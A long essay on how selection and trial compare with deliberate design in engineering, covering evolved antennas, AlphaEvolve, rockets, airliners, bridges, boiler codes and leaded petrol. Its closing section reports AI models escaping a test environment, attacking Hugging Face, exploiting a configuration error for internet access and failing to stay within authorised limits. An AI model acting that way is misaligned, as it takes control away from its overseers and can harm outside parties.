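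### An antenna that flew

The best-known evolved hardware in service is a bent-wire antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which consisted of three satellites about half a metre across. The mission's managers hired a contractor, who used conventional methods to design a helical antenna. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) describes how a team at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved an alternative.

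The team's program built each antenna from instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how strongly the antenna would transmit in each direction and how much of the signal it would reflect back. The program multiplied several penalties together to get one score, then bred new antennas from those with the lowest scores. The initial design took about 10 hours of computing, according to SpaceNews.

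NASA lowered the satellites' orbit while the first evolved antenna was in flight tests. The satellites then also had to transmit nearly straight along the antenna's axis. The first antenna had four identical arms, whose signals cancel in that direction, so it no longer met the requirements. The engineers understood the reason and switched the search to antennas with a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to make accurately, and rewarded an even signal because the satellites would spin. Within a month they had a new prototype, and test-chamber measurements confirmed that it met the requirements. NASA launched it in March 2006.

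On a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's helical antennas. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's. These figures come from the team that evolved the antenna and cover only one contractor's design, so another human designer might have come closer to the evolved antenna's performance.

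The ST5 antenna didn't have the problem that Thompson's circuit had, because the physics of a metal wire is well known and the simulator was accurate. The simulator also left out the peculiarities of any particular piece of wire, so the evolved design could not depend on them. The main danger was an error in the simulator, which the chamber test could reveal.

### Programs that a language model changes

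Older evolutionary programs mutate code at random, and most random changes to a computer program break it. Language models can now generate the changes instead. Google DeepMind used this method in FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, and in its successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a problem description, a simple program that solves the problem badly, and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system shows a language model some of the better programs so far, asks for modified versions, and runs these through the evaluator. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to software that computes on encrypted data, only high-scoring programs that give correct answers enter the program database. The system also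 keeps separate groups of programs, or programs that differ in features such as length, so that one early success does not dominate the search.

AlphaEvolve combines selection with a good deal of prediction, since the language model that proposes changes has learned from existing programs which ones are likely to work. DeepMind says it needs thousands of these proposals, where FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

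Other researchers have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems when all three had the same computing budget. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker because it uses published scores and the budgets may have differed.

How much we can trust the resulting programs depends on the evaluator. Anyone can use algebra to check that the 48-multiplication method works for every pair of matrices. AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which DeepMind says frees an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Engineers have to keep monitoring this rule because algebra can't show that it will suit next year's jobs.

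A good evaluator can take longer to build than the search takes to run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing early results. This supports Toffoli's point that much of the engineering goes into the score, although the experts did not have to find the solutions themselves. The upside-down scoring scale in Ganesan's sorting run shows how easily an evaluator can be wrong.

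### When selection did better

Selection worked best where people could measure a result much more easily than they could work out how to produce it. Enzyme designers could not calculate energies accurately enough, and nobody could have written down the equations for Thompson's circuit. In both cases, a physical test took seconds or cost pennies, and it harmed no one.

The team used selection to find the antenna's shape even though it had an excellent model. A simulator can predict how a given wire will perform, but it cannot directly produce a wire from a desired performance. Selection could search for that wire using few resources because the trials took place inside the simulator. A better model therefore does not always favour design, since it can also let engineers select among many more variants before they build anything.

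The proteins, circuits and programs mostly worked under tested conditions and were less reliable elsewhere, with some exceptions. For example, Thompson's circuit correctly sorted any tone above 4.5 kHz from any tone below 1.6 kHz, although it had evolved with only two tones as input. Nobody could have relied on this in advance, and the same circuit failed when the room got cold.

Raman and Wagner (2010) point out that designed systems also often fail badly under disturbances their designers did not anticipate. Designers guard against some of these disturbances with safety margins, and people who use selection can get similar protection by testing under harsher conditions than they expect in use.

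These cases probably make selection look better than it is, because researchers tend to publish the searches that worked. Toffoli wrote in 2000 that after thirty years, evolutionary programs played only a modest role in engineering. Research on evolving circuits directly on chips also slowed soon after Thompson's success. Whitley and colleagues blame the slowdown on the manufacturer, which stopped making the one suitable chip, while others have pointed to slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits.

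Designers have the same incentive to publish successes, but enzyme designers do report how many of their designs failed: 51 of 59 in 2008 and 70 of 73 in the main 2025 series. A comparable figure for directed evolution would have to include projects abandoned after a few rounds without improvement, and chemists rarely publish those.

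## What rockets, aircraft and bridges show

Engineering history, like the record on evolved enzymes, mostly leaves out abandoned attempts. Bridges that fall are officially investigated and described in textbooks, but few people study the similar bridges that stayed up. Firms that ran out of money leave even fewer records. SpaceX lost its first three rockets between 2006 and 2008, and its founder, Elon Musk, has said that it had money for only one more. The fourth reached orbit, so people now cite SpaceX as proof that a company can learn by flying. People rarely cite Beal Aerospace, another privately funded rocket company, which closed in 2000 without putting anything into orbit.

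A case history can still show how a method found or missed a particular fault, but it seldom shows how often the method works. Estimating that would also require the cases nobody wrote up, and projects are hard to compare because they rarely share the same goal, budget and starting knowledge.

### The Wrights and Langley

In late 1903 two American teams tried to fly a powered aircraft with a pilot. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department and an excellent 52-horsepower engine. His unpiloted steam-driven models had flown more than half a mile in 1896. His team scaled up the design, put a pilot aboard and launched the aircraft by catapult from a houseboat on the Potomac. It fell into the river in October and again on 8 December. Nine days later, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Their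 engine had about 12 horsepower, and they had spent around $1,000.

The Wrights had started with gliders. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Engineers at the time calculated lift by multiplying the wing's area, the square of the speed, a coefficient for the wing's shape and a general constant for air pressure. The brothers built a wind tunnel, compared some 200 small wing shapes and worked out that the accepted constant was about 50% too high. Their 1902 glider flew roughly as calculated, but in some turns it slid towards the lower wing and spun into the sand, a fault the tunnel could not have shown them. They worked out why, replaced the fixed tail with a movable rudder and made several hundred more glides that autumn.

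This was iterative design in which a failed trial did little damage, because the glider flew slowly, a few feet above soft sand. Langley got only two full-size trials, each of which took months to prepare and could have drowned the pilot. He had learned a good deal about lift and engines from his models, but nothing about how a pilot would control the machine. Enlarging a wing also makes it weaker in proportion to its weight. Historians still disagree about whether the wings or the catapult caused the crashes.

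With only two teams, luck may have mattered too. Otto Lilienthal, whose data the Wrights started from, had made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. If one of the Wrights had died the same way in 1902, Langley's decision to fly models first might now look wiser.

### Bombs in a rocket engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. In June 1962, combustion instability destroyed an F-1 on a test stand. In the F-1, an injector, a plate with thousands of small holes, sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber. If a pressure wave crosses the chamber, the propellants burn faster where the pressure is high. This can strengthen the wave enough to wreck the engine in a fraction of a second.

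Engineers had a theory of why such waves grow, but they couldn't calculate which injector would stop them. They used the theory to choose what kinds of change to try, such as adding baffles to the face of the injector to break up waves that travel across it. NASA and Rocketdyne, the engine's manufacturer, ran about 2,000 full-scale tests over several years, trying many arrangements of baffles and holes. The final injector had 13 compartments and wider fuel holes than the early ones.

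The instability was erratic, so a bad injector could fire many times without trouble. To rule out an instability rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the engineers would have needed about 300 firings, all of them stable. Instead, they set off small bombs inside the running engine and measured how quickly the waves died down, so that every firing tested the injector's stability. In the final design, the waves died down within a tenth of a second.

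Sixty-five F-1 engines flew on 13 rockets, and none failed. By itself, this record shows only that the failure rate was probably below about 4.5% per engine per flight. The bomb tests are better evidence, because they exposed the engine to a disturbance worse than any its designers expected in flight. But the engineers ended up with a working injector and no general method for designing the next one, and makers of large engines still have to test for instability.

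### SpaceX and NASA

The Space Launch System (SLS) is NASA's rocket for sending people to the Moon. NASA analysed and tested its parts for years on the ground before flying it. SpaceX instead flies prototypes early and expects to lose some. The table compares SLS with SpaceX's main rocket, Falcon 9, and with Starship, the much larger rocket it is still developing.

| | SLS | Falcon 9 | Starship |
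|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | November 2022 | June 2010 | April 2023 |
| Development cost | Over $20 billion by the first flight | About $300 million for the first version | More than $3 billion by May 2023, including the launch site |
| Flights by the end of 2025 | 1 | Over 500 | 11 |
| Failures by the end of 2025 | None | 2 in flight, 1 on the launch pad | Upper stage lost on 6 flights |

Falcon 9 offers the nearest thing to a fair comparison of costs, because NASA estimated in 2011 that the same rocket would have cost about $4 billion under the agency's usual methods, or $1.7 billion with a more commercial type of contract. These estimates come from a cost model that NASA based on its earlier projects. They also cover the whole way of running a project, including contracts, staffing and paperwork, so they don't isolate how much SpaceX saved by testing in flight.

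SpaceX made landing trials cheap by using Falcon 9 first-stage boosters that had already done their work for a paying customer. Other companies let such boosters fall into the sea, so SpaceX lost little when a landing failed. It first landed one successfully in December 2015, after several crashes.

Starship's trials have been much more expensive, and others have borne some of the harm. The first flight wrecked the launch pad and scattered concrete over the surrounding area. In January and March 2025, upper stages broke up near Caribbean islands and airlines had to divert flights. SpaceX had brought the upper stage down under control on three consecutive flights before it introduced a redesigned version, which it lost on the next three. Flying early has not kept the project on schedule either. In 2017, Musk hoped to land cargo on Mars in 2022.

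SLS was late too. Congress ordered it in 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. It had flown once by the end of 2025. That flight succeeded, but a single success is compatible with almost any failure rate. Confidence in SLS rests on analysis, ground tests and the service record of its main engines and boosters, which come from the Space Shuttle.

That first flight also revealed a fault in the Orion capsule's heat shield, which lost chunks of charred material on the way back to Earth. NASA took two years to explain it. The ground tests had missed the fault because they heated the shield more harshly than part of the capsule's return did. Under the gentler heating, the surface charred less and gas built up underneath until the material cracked.

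NASA could hardly have copied SpaceX's approach with SLS. Its inspector general estimated in 2022 that each SLS would cost about $2.2 billion to build, so the rockets for 11 test flights would have cost more than $24 billion. Congress had also required NASA to keep using Shuttle parts and contractors where possible, and NASA planned to carry people on the second flight. Falcon 9 had launched more than 80 times before it first carried people in 2020. A public agency might not get money for another rocket after six had exploded, whereas SpaceX's owners have so far been willing to pay for more.

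### The Comet

The British manufacturer de Havilland tested its Comet, the first jet airliner, carefully on the ground before it carried passengers in 1952. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up in the air over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. Both cabins had burst from metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads. A cabin swells slightly each time the crew pressurises it during a climb. One Comet had made about 1,290 flights and the other about 900.

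De Havilland had put a section of cabin through about 18,000 pressure cycles before it cracked. Its engineers had first loaded the same section to twice the normal pressure to check its strength, which permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points. When they released the pressure, the surrounding metal squeezed these points, so cracks grew more slowly there. The strength test had made the section far more durable than the aircraft that passengers flew in.

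Government investigators submerged another Comet's cabin in a water tank and pumped water in and out to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, counting its real flights, and the crack began at the corner of a window. The stress near such corners reached about 70% of the metal's breaking strength, much more than de Havilland's calculations for the whole cabin had suggested. In the wreckage of the first aircraft, the crack had started at a similar corner in an opening for a radio aerial.

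Manufacturers then stopped overloading samples before testing them for fatigue. They also began to design structures so that if one part cracked, other parts could carry the load long enough for inspectors to find the damage. This approach still depended on inspectors finding the crack in time, and in 1977 part of a Boeing 707's tail came off near Lusaka because nobody had. Regulators soon required manufacturers to calculate how fast cracks would grow and schedule inspections accordingly.

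### Why some faults wait for the customer

De Havilland's test differed from real use in a way that nobody thought important. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines many small failures of this kind in two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One machine checked dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Users found 27 problems serious enough to repair, and 22 of them surprised both the users and the developers.

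For 15 of the 22 surprises, the information needed to prevent the problem existed while the developers were designing the machines. In 10 of those cases, the developers had it. For example, they knew the factory would put solder paste on the boards, but in the laboratory they used adhesive tape instead to avoid the rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the small mounds of paste pushed the components sideways.

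The component placer also failed on pale yellow boards, because its camera couldn't make out the metal patterns against them. The sample boards the factory had sent the developers happened to be green. Factory staff knew that the colours varied but had no reason to mention it. Colour started to matter only when the developers chose a camera, and yellow became a problem only with that particular camera and its lighting. A list of everything that might matter would have to pair every property of the boards with every property of the machine, which was still changing. If each had 100 properties, there would be 10,000 pairs to check.

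Running the machine in the factory reveals such conflicts without anyone having to list them, because the machine stops working. Engineers can then work backwards from the symptom. Most of the conflicts present from the start became apparent within a month of installation. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, add that different settings contain different clues about a fault, so engineers may have to look in more than one place.

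No earlier test could have revealed the other seven surprises, because people created them after the machines arrived. In one case, engineers thinned the plastic coating on the boards to solve an unrelated problem. The solder checker's laser then passed through the coating and measured the wrong surface.

The study covers only diagnosed problems with two machines in one company, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. The developers could also have avoided some surprises by using real solder or asking for boards of every colour. Von Hippel and Tyre accept this, and think designers should spend more on anticipating faults when failures cost more, such as in nuclear plants.

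### Downer's account of airliners

Airliners are among the most reliable machines people have built, even though their makers can't wait for customers to find the faults. US regulators expect each critical system to run for over a billion hours on average between failures, which no test can show. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that calculation can't show it either, because engineers have to judge whether each test resembles real use closely enough. When they fire dead birds into a running engine, for instance, they have to choose the type, number and speed of the birds, and experts still argue about all three. A small error in such judgements hardly matters if the target is one failure in 1,000 hours, but it can invalidate a claim of one in a billion.

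But most airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer attributes this reliability to long experience with one basic design, which manufacturers have kept for about 70 years and changed slowly. Thousands of nearly identical aircraft fly for most of the day, so rare faults do appear, and investigators go to great lengths to find the causes. Their findings still apply to the next model because it is so similar. Regulators then predict that a new model will do about as well as the old one. Downer compares this to an army rating its rifles by how often they have jammed.

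Airliner manufacturers let others try new technology first. Air forces had used composite materials and electronic flight controls for decades before airliners depended on them. Military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, so airliners are safe partly because military crews took the risk of testing new technology.

Downer's counterexample is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which broke with the usual design in almost every respect. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. He concludes that it was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for this, because even if Concorde's true rate had been one fatal crash per million flights, it would have had about a 5% chance of at least one in 50,000 flights. Concorde's operators had also not learned enough from its service record, which included decades of warnings. The crash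 happened after a burst tyre sent debris into a fuel tank, and investigators found that Concorde's tyres had burst or deflated 57 times before, piercing tanks in six cases.

The Boeing 787's battery failures support Downer's argument better. Lithium-ion batteries of this kind were new to airliners, and Boeing calculated that one would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two failed within days of each other in January 2013, when the fleet had flown about 52,000 hours. That is nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had enclosed the batteries in steel boxes that vent outside.

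### What certification can add

Downer accepts that analysis is vital up to a point, but some computer scientists think it supports much stronger claims than he allows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a theory that would start from how confident experts are that a program has no faults.

The standards for critical software require so much checking that a program that passes may well have no faults, in which case it will not fail however long it runs.

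Suppose experts are confident to degree c that a program has no faults, and that a faulty one would fail with probability q on each flight. The chance of n flights without a failure is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

This probability never falls below c. Flights without failures raise it, since a faulty program would probably have failed by then. If c is 90% and the program has a clean record so far, the chance that it will double that record without failing is at least 97%, whatever q is. An engineer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate can claim only a 50% chance.

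*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar methods for self-driving cars whose software changes. Engineers can count some of the driving from before a change as evidence if they have reason to think the change was an improvement. This expresses Downer's point about small changes mathematically. But both results depend heavily on the experts' initial confidence, and it is hard to check whether experts who claimed 90% confidence should have claimed 60%.

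### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a test case for both views. It was a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s, with larger engines that sat further forward on the wings. According to the University of Michigan's *Boeing 737 Max*, the new engine position sometimes made the nose pitch up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. Approval was less strict for new versions of an existing type, on the assumption that they were largely the same.

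MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) recounts that between the crashes, Boeing warned operators about the fault and US regulators ordered changes to the flight manual. In December 2018 the regulators estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, authorities around the world grounded nearly 400 aircraft, and US regulators did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

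In Downer's terms, the regulators relied on a service record that didn't cover the new part. But the MAX also exposes a weakness in his account, because it looked like the kind of small change he considers safe. Downer concedes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can never fully define a "light modification". If people can tell only after a crash that a change was too big, his principle gives them little guidance beforehand.

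An ordinary failure modes analysis could have caught this fault, since it is supposed to cover the loss of a single sensor. Boeing did consider unwanted nose-down commands, but it assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. According to a congressional investigation, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Downer himself calls the crashes avoidable design shortcomings.

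The 737 MAX crashes are also evidence against the certification theory. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* points out that the MCAS software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. Experts could have been completely and correctly confident that the code had no faults, even though the aircraft was unsafe.

Relying on a long record also means assuming that the factory keeps working as before. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it, even though Boeing had known how to bolt panels on for decades.

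### Bridges every thirty years

Bridge designers also stretch successful designs. In 1977 the British engineers Sibly and Walker noticed that major bridge failures had occurred roughly 30 years apart since the 1840s. They argued that in each case designers had made a familiar type of bridge longer or lighter until a factor that earlier designers could safely ignore became the main danger.

| Year | Bridge | Years since the previous failure | What designers had treated as minor |
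|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | | Twisting of long iron girders |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | 32 | Side wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | 28 | The bridge's own weight |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | 33 | Oscillation in the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales | 30 | Buckling of thin steel plates |

If an engineer doubles every dimension of a bridge, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-sectional area of each part rises only fourfold, so the stress from the bridge's own weight doubles. The designers of the Quebec Bridge lengthened its main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the weight. The bridge collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers.

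Sibly and Walker suggest that engineers forget why their predecessors were careful after about 30 years. The engineer and historian Henry Petroski projected this pattern forward and expected another failure around 2000. London's Millennium footbridge opened in June 2000 and swayed so much under its first crowds that its owners closed it two days later. Supporters of the pattern sometimes count it as the next case, but it is a weak example because the bridge didn't fall and nobody was seriously hurt.

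The 30-year cycle is probably an effect of how Sibly and Walker selected their five bridges from a much longer list. If failures came at random at the same average rate, four gaps in a row would all fall between 28 and 33 years less than once in 10,000 times. But the selection omits a railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, which collapsed in 1876 and killed about 90 people, and the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia, which collapsed in 1967 and killed 46. With those two included, the gaps range from three years to 33.

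The explanation could be right even if there is no cycle, since investigators found a neglected danger in most of these cases. But five failures alone can't show how risky it is to stretch a design, because many stretched designs worked. The George Washington Bridge in New York opened in 1931 with a main span nearly twice as long as any before it, and it is still in use.

### Landing gear in hindsight

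Successes can mislead as much as failures, because in hindsight each feature of a successful layout can seem like something any good engineer would have foreseen. Airliners from rival companies look alike, for example, and according to Air & Space Magazine's *How the 747 Got Its Hump*, this is because the overall layout mostly evolves, even though engineers design every part deliberately.

In a 1994 article, Walter Vincenti examined one such feature, wheels that fold away in flight. In the early 1930s the American designer Jack Northrop built fast aircraft with fixed wheels inside streamlined covers. Vincenti found that this choice was reasonable, although later writers treated it as a puzzling mistake because retractable wheels soon became standard on fast aircraft. Retractable wheels reduced drag, but the mechanism was heavy, complicated and likely to jam, and Northrop's aircraft performed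 about as well as their rivals.

As engines improved and aircraft flew faster, retractable wheels became clearly better than fixed ones. The power needed to push fixed wheels through the air grows with the cube of the speed, so an aircraft that flies twice as fast needs eight times as much, while the folding mechanism weighs about the same at any speed. Designers in 1930 did not know how quickly speeds would rise. They tried wheel covers of several shapes and wheels that folded backwards, inwards or outwards, and each designer had calculations to justify the choice.

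Vincenti took this as support for Donald Campbell's idea of blind variation, but he already favoured that idea, and this is a single case. Some designers did bet on retractable wheels early, for reasons that proved right. But when several designers make different bets, one of them is likely to be right, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much that designer foresaw. Many small private aircraft still have fixed wheels, because Northrop's reasoning holds at their speeds.

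## Whether markets reward reliability

Customers' orders and engineers' calculations both helped determine which landing gear stayed in production. Some economists think such competition produces sensible products even when nobody in the industry can explain why they succeed. Whether those products are also reliable depends on what customers can find out about failures and who pays for them.

### Survival without understanding

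In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms can succeed without knowing why. Profitable firms stay in business and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their reasoning. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving.

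A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so if they all sell poor products, a slightly better one is enough. A long life also doesn't prove that a firm is good at anything. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm that has lasted a century may have been lucky in the same way, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

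Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made the stronger claim that economists can assume firms maximise profits, because firms that happen to act as if they were doing so will grow and the others will shrink. *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary theories of business, points out that Alchian expected selection to produce only relatively good results, not the best possible ones.

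Sidney Winter criticised this argument in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Selection can make a behaviour more common only if firms keep behaving that way. A firm that did well because of one good decision may decide differently next year, after it has grown. Rivals who want to copy it have to work out which of its habits made it successful. Where competition is weak, a badly run firm can survive for a long time. Winter's objections apply to reliability too, since a manufacturer can win orders for years on the reputation of its old products while work at its factory becomes careless.

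*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied American factories that made simple products such as concrete, ice and white bread. For these products, the study could measure how much a factory physically produced with its labour, materials and equipment separately from how much money it got for the output. Survival depended on profitability, so an efficient factory with few customers could close while a less efficient one with strong demand stayed open. Efficiency still helped factories survive, and by more than earlier studies had suggested. Those studies measured output in dollars, which understated the productivity of efficient factories because they tended to charge less.

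Foster and colleagues did not measure reliability, which hardly varies between blocks of ice. But reliability probably affects a firm's survival in the same indirect way. It helps a firm survive if customers pay more for it or it saves the firm money, and otherwise it only adds to the firm's costs.

### When a reliable product pays

Suppose a firm earns $20 million a year from a pump and could earn $30 million by fitting a cheaper bearing that wears out early. Customers don't notice for T years. Then they all leave, and the firm earns nothing more from the pump. If the firm discounts future money at a rate r per year, the cheap bearing pays when

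(1 + r)^T > 3

because the extra $10 million a year until then is worth more than the $20 million a year it loses afterwards. At a discount rate of 10%, the cheap bearing pays if customers take about 12 years or more to find out. A bearing that fails within a year would ruin the firm, so here competition favours the better one.

Competition favours the better bearing only if customers notice that pumps are failing and connect the failures with this manufacturer. If only half of them do and the rest keep buying, the firm still earns $15 million a year after the discovery, and the cheap bearing pays if the discovery takes a little over four years. Failures also have to come early enough for the lost sales to matter. Managers who doubt that the firm will last, or who expect to leave it, care less about the future. If they discount future profits at 20%, the cheap bearing pays if the discovery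 takes only six years, even if every customer would then leave.

The firm also has to bear the loss when its product fails. If a burst pump floods the neighbours, customers may not care much, and the firm loses little unless a court makes it pay. The firm must also survive its mistakes to learn from them. Bankruptcy removes a bad manufacturer from the market, but a new one may not know why the old one failed.

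### Reliable pumps at unreliable prices

The problem is worse if customers can't tell a good product from a bad one when they buy it. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars, that bad products can then drive out good ones.

Say a reliable pump costs $80 to make and is worth $100 to a customer, while an unreliable one costs $40 and is worth $50. Half the pumps on the market are reliable. A customer who can't tell which is which will pay at most $75, the average value. The makers of reliable pumps would lose $5 on each one, so they stop making them. Customers notice that the pumps have got worse and pay no more than $50. Customers and the makers of reliable pumps would have been better off if those pumps had sold for $90, but nobody could prove which pumps were reliable.

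If at least 60% of the pumps were reliable, customers would pay at least $80 and the makers of reliable pumps could stay in the market. Even then, any of them could save $40 a pump by making unreliable ones instead and still charge the same price.

Warranties can solve this for early failures. Suppose 5% of reliable pumps and 60% of unreliable ones fail within the warranty period, and a maker promises a full refund on a price of $90. The refunds cost the reliable maker $4.50 a pump, which leaves a profit of $5.50. They cost the unreliable maker $54, so he loses $4 on each pump and can't afford to make the same promise. But a two-year warranty doesn't cover a pump that fails in its tenth year, and any warranty is worthless once the maker has gone bankrupt.

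### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

Courts can make firms pay for harm to people who never bought the product. In a 1984 paper, the legal economist Steven Shavell compared this kind of liability with regulation, in which the government sets safety rules before anything goes wrong. Liability lets firms choose the cheapest way to reduce their risks, which they usually know more about than a regulator does. But it works badly when a firm can't pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the harm is spread among many people or takes years to appear.

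Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so equipment that prevents the accident for $200,000 a year is worth buying. But if the company has only $10 million in assets, that is the most it can lose. Its own expected loss is $10,000 a year, so a purely selfish owner would rather take the risk.

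A regulator could require the equipment if she knows that it works and what it costs. She could also require the owner to insure against the full damage. The insurer would then risk losing a billion dollars, which would give it a strong reason to insist on the equipment. Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is enough in general and that governments should often use both.

### Steam boilers

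Insurers played a large part in making steam boilers safer. In the nineteenth century, boilers often burst on riverboats and in factories. An explosion on the Mississippi steamboat Sultana in April 1865 killed more than 1,100 people. Some businessmen and engineers in Hartford, Connecticut, had been discussing the causes of such explosions for years, and in 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It insured boilers and inspected them regularly.

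Most factory owners never saw a boiler explode, so they could learn little from their own experience. An insurer that covered thousands of boilers saw failures every year, had to pay for them, and could compare the boilers that burst with those that did not. It could then charge more for a dangerous boiler or refuse to insure it.

This didn't protect people who worked near uninsured boilers, and several hundred American boilers a year were still exploding around 1900. In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a hidden crack in a lap joint, where the edges of the steel plate overlap. The overlap keeps the boiler from being perfectly round, so the plate bends slightly next to the rivets each time the pressure rises. Cracks can grow there for years, hidden from inspectors.

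Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907. Other states began to write different ones, which was a nuisance for manufacturers who sold boilers across the country. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to write a common code, and it published the first edition in 1915. The code limited lap joints to small boilers and gave a formula for the highest pressure a boiler shell could safely hold:

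P = S × t × E / (R × F)

S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the joint as a fraction of the plate's, R the radius of the shell and F the safety factor, normally 5. A half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches gives an allowable pressure of about 147 pounds per square inch. Anyone could now check a boiler from its drawing. The physics in the formula was old, but burst boilers had taught engineers which joints to distrust and how much margin to leave.

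Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though boilers ran at higher pressures. The code contributed to this, as did better steel, welding and automatic controls. But it took 49 years to get from the first American boiler insurer to a common code, even though boilers met most of the conditions for a market to work. Failures were obvious, the boiler's owner was usually identifiable, and the owner's property was often destroyed.

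### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol met almost none of those conditions. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Drivers could hear the improvement immediately, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

The market and the government did respond to the harm that came quickly. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died of lead poisoning, and workers died at other plants too. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. A government committee then examined 252 drivers and garage workers, found no good reason to ban leaded petrol, and warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful. Sales resumed in 1926 with stricter precautions in the factories.

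Lead from petrol harmed people too slowly and too mildly for anyone buying it to notice. It lowered children's IQ by a few points on average, which researchers could detect only by comparing large groups. American regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%, largely because of this reduction and partly because food companies stopped using lead solder in cans.

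Better information alone would probably not have persuaded drivers to switch to unleaded petrol. In a city with 100,000 cars, a parent who switched would remove only about 1/100,000 of the lead in the city's exhaust fumes. She would pay the whole extra cost, and her children would breathe almost the same air. Competition had selected leaded petrol because it was very good at keeping engines running smoothly at low cost.

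### AI developers under pressure

An AI model that gives wrong answers annoys its paying customers, as a faulty boiler does, and they can switch to another model the same day. But if a developer loses control of a model during testing, the harm may fall on strangers, as it did with leaded petrol, and customers may never hear of it.

Competition has weakened at least one safety commitment. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this promise in February 2026, and the news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But having a close rival doesn't make a model any safer. Anthropic can answer that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead, but that answer still makes competition the reason not to pause.

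OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, slowed down later that year after its own failures. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, following an escape from a test environment that led to an attack on the company Hugging Face. In September another model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

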